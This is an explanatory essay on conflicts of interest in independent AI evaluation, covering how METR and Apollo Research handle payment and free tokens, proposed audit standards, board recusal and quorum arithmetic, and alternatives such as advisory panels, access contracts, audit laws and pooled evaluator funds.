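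METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free tokens, which cover research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator may have no alternative to free tokens when testing an unreleased model, which has no public price. But METR could buy the tokens it uses for ordinary research and engineering, as Redwood Research did in 2024, and accept free ones only for work it couldn't do without the company's help.

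Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, handles money in nearly the opposite way. It thinks evaluators deserve fair payment and generally charges a market rate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets limits on those deals:

- Payment can't depend on the outcome of the work.
- Apollo takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
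- Anyone with a financial interest in a company sits out the evaluation of that company.
- Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

A fee is clearer than free tokens because both sides know what the company paid and what it bought. But it also gives Apollo a reason to keep its customers. The published norms don't limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one company, so a client that supplied half of it would have a lot of influence without breaking the norms. The ban on investments became more important in January 2026, when Apollo announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

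Neither organisation's published rules clearly cover directors. METR's short public statement on conflicts is about the accuracy and impartiality of its assessments and contains nothing specific about its board, though it links to a fuller policy that may go further. Apollo's recusal rule applies to "any individual" with a financial interest, which could include a director, but it removes that person only from the "specific evaluation". A director who owned OpenAI shares could stay out of every test of OpenAI's models and still vote on how many of those tests Apollo should do.

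### AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing*

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set common terms for the field with AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists AEF-1 among the standards its staff contributed to, so some of the organisations the rules would bind helped write them. This is usual for professional standards. Evaluators know best where companies have pressured them, but they also have a reason to avoid rules they couldn't meet.

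*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several of AEF-1's terms. Payment can't depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts, including financial dependence on the company, and be free to choose their methods. Kalkar and colleagues also cite 2025 guidance by Stosz and colleagues, apparently AEF-1 itself, under which people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in it.

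A family rule of that kind would have covered Holden Karnofsky's link to Anthropic through his wife if he had been testing models. But he was an officer of the organisation that did the testing, and a rule for people who evaluate a company doesn't obviously apply to someone who governs the evaluator.

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further than AEF-1 and sets out a long-term plan for audits of AI companies:

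| Subject | Proposal | Exception or open question |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Lead auditors hold none directly in the company they audit | Other people on the audit may hold shares if they disclose them |
| Revenue | No audit firm depends materially on one client | Other industries use limits of 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, but the paper fixes no figure for AI |
| Registers | The public can look up auditors' affiliations and financial stakes | The details remain to be settled |
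| Waiting periods | People wait when they move in either direction between auditor and company | Recent employees could do narrow technical work under someone else's lead |
| Other services | Audit firms keep auditing separate from consulting | |
| Who pays | The field moves away from direct payment by the audited company | The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 |

A revenue limit would be hard to meet in such a small market. An auditor that earned all its income equally from five frontier AI companies would get 20 per cent from each, which is above both limits. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A firm that did one such audit a year for a company would need total annual fees of $3 million to $6 million to stay within a 10 per cent limit, or $2 million to $4 million to stay within 15 per cent. The firm could reach those totals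 by auditing ordinary businesses that use AI. Alternatively, regulators could accept a higher limit, which the paper suggests may be necessary.

The exceptions for shares reflect the same shortage, because many people who understand frontier models own part of a company that builds them. Former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares quickly. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should make it easier for its former staff to sell, though sale restrictions may delay this.

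These proposals cover the people who carry out audits and the firms they work for, but do not specifically mention the directors of an audit organisation. An OpenAI employee who joined the board of a nonprofit auditor might fall under the waiting period for "personnel", but she wouldn't be a lead auditor and would bring the nonprofit no revenue. She would probably still violate the general principle that auditors should be free from commercial influence. A clearer standard would apply the rules on shares, family and employment to everyone who can hire or dismiss the lead auditor or set the lead auditor's budget.

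### Recusal on a six-member board

In May 2026, three of the Cooperative AI Foundation's six directors worked for frontier AI companies, if Microsoft counts as one. A recusal rule could require all three directors on such a board to withdraw from any matter that affects those companies.

Three directors are left to decide, which may be too few for a valid meeting. California's default quorum, the number of directors who must be present, is a majority of the seats, or four on this board. If the conflicted directors come to the start of the meeting and then leave, the others can carry on, but a decision then needs a majority of the required quorum. That is three votes, so all three remaining directors would have to agree. The nonprofit can avoid this by setting a lower quorum in its bylaws, though California doesn't allow fewer than two on a board of this size.

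English charities often use a lower threshold. The Charity Commission's model articles for charitable companies suggest a quorum of two trustees or a third of the trustees, whichever is greater, and don't count trustees who can't vote on the matter. Under these articles, the Cooperative AI Foundation's three trustees without a company job would be enough for a quorum, and two of them could outvote the third. But one of the three works for the main funder, which might be a different kind of conflict. If that trustee also withdrew, two would be left, and the chair's casting vote could let one of them decide the matter.

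Recusal also works much better for some decisions than for others:

| Decision | Who should withdraw | What recusal achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept free model use from one company | Its employee, and perhaps those of its rivals | It takes the conflicted votes out of a clear, separate decision |
| Whether to support a bill on frontier AI | All three | It works, but half the board then speaks for the whole nonprofit |
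| How much to spend on testing company models | All three, if the board votes on it separately | Little, if the item is part of a single vote on the whole budget |
| Whom to appoint as chief executive | Nobody, under most policies | Nothing, although the choice affects every later project |
| Which risks to study over the next five years | Nobody, or all three | It either does nothing or excludes half the board from its main job |
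| Whether to pursue an idea that staff never propose | Nobody, because there is no vote | Nothing |

GovAI's old two-level recusal rule, which kept strongly conflicted people out of both the discussion and the decision, would help with the first two rows but not the last three. The chief executive would still answer to all six directors, including any who had recused themselves.

Splitting the budget into separate votes would extend recusal a little further, because the company directors could then vote on rent and salaries but not on model testing. However, they could still squeeze the testing budget by voting to spend more on everything else. Strict enough rules would leave the company directors with so little to vote on that the nonprofit would have no reason to give them votes.

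Adding a seventh director with no company ties would solve several of these problems. Four directors would remain after the recusals, which meets California's default quorum for a board of seven, and no single director would have a veto. The three company directors would also go from half the board to a minority, as the Institute of Medicine's rule requires. When nobody withdraws, they could no longer block a proposal that all the other directors supported.

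### Alternatives to a voting seat

A nonprofit can get much of what it wants from company people without giving them a vote.

| Arrangement | What the nonprofit gets | Power on the company's side | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting seat | Regular attention from someone with legal duties to the nonprofit | A vote on the budget and chief executive, and in California a right to inspect records | Recusal can't cover the broadest decisions |
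| Non-voting adviser | Knowledge and introductions | Persuasion | The adviser may give little time, and outsiders can't trace the influence |
| Technical advisory panel | Several opinions on a specific question | Persuasion, shared with other members | It is slower, and members may share the same assumptions |
| Contract for access | Agreed data, staff time and publication rights | The company can refuse to sign or renew | It depends on the company's willingness |
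| Legal right of access | Information that the company has to provide | It can contest a request | It covers only the work and the evaluators named in the law |

A technical panel would be the closest substitute for a company director's expertise. A nonprofit planning a study of hidden reasoning could send written questions about the method to two company researchers, two academics and a former employee. It could publish their answers with the finished study, so readers could see whether the nonprofit had weakened a test after an objection from industry. The panel wouldn't need to see unpublished results about its members' employers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes similar information barriers among METR staff, for sensitive policy projects as well as technical ones.

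The panel's independence would still depend on who chose its members. Kalkar and colleagues cite work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva on the "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and AI company staff. A panel drawn entirely from that circle could share its blind spots even if no member had a current industry tie.

Contracts are a better way to secure access than a friendly director, because they can specify terms that a director could only try to arrange. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as company staff who do similar work, and that the company explain any refusal of a request for further access. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would control the text and say whether a redaction affected its conclusions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting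 outside evaluators with ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment.

Those promises could make board seats less useful for getting access, but the companies would still host the evaluators and could change the terms. Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may also come to see its problems as the staff do. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. Kalkar and colleagues are more sceptical, and see evaluation on the companies' terms as an early sign of capture.

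Laws could remove some of that discretion. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developers. But the developer still hires the auditor, and the financial independence rule might not exclude an audit nonprofit whose board includes an unpaid director from an AI company. California's SB 813, from September 2026, lets the state recognise qualified evaluators but doesn't require any company to use one.

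Kalkar and colleagues go further, proposing that the evaluator list the information it needs, an oversight body check that the request is proportionate, and an arbitrator settle disputes. If the company still withheld something, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A company would then gain less from refusing, since the public would learn why the evaluation had failed.

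They also want companies to pay into a common fund, controlled by neither the companies nor the evaluators, that would choose the evaluator for each job. An experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this idea. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected plants to have their pollution auditors assigned at random and paid from a central pool. The researchers also rechecked some of the auditors' readings and later paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions.

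The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't isolate the effect of central payment. The old system was also badly corrupted, which left more room for improvement than there may be in AI evaluation. The experiment is still stronger evidence than exists for any rule about board seats, because the researchers assigned the new incentives at random and measured what the auditors did.

Control of the fund would matter as much as the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, could convene the founding members and provide the initial money. This might be the fastest way to start, since the forum already exists and its members can afford it. But if the forum also chose the evaluators, the companies would be picking their own examiners. The Health Effects Institute avoided this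 by bringing in a government sponsor and keeping both industry and government sponsors off its committees.

Laws and pooled funds would mainly help organisations that carry out required audits. A nonprofit that wanted to study something an official audit didn't cover would still need the company's cooperation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.
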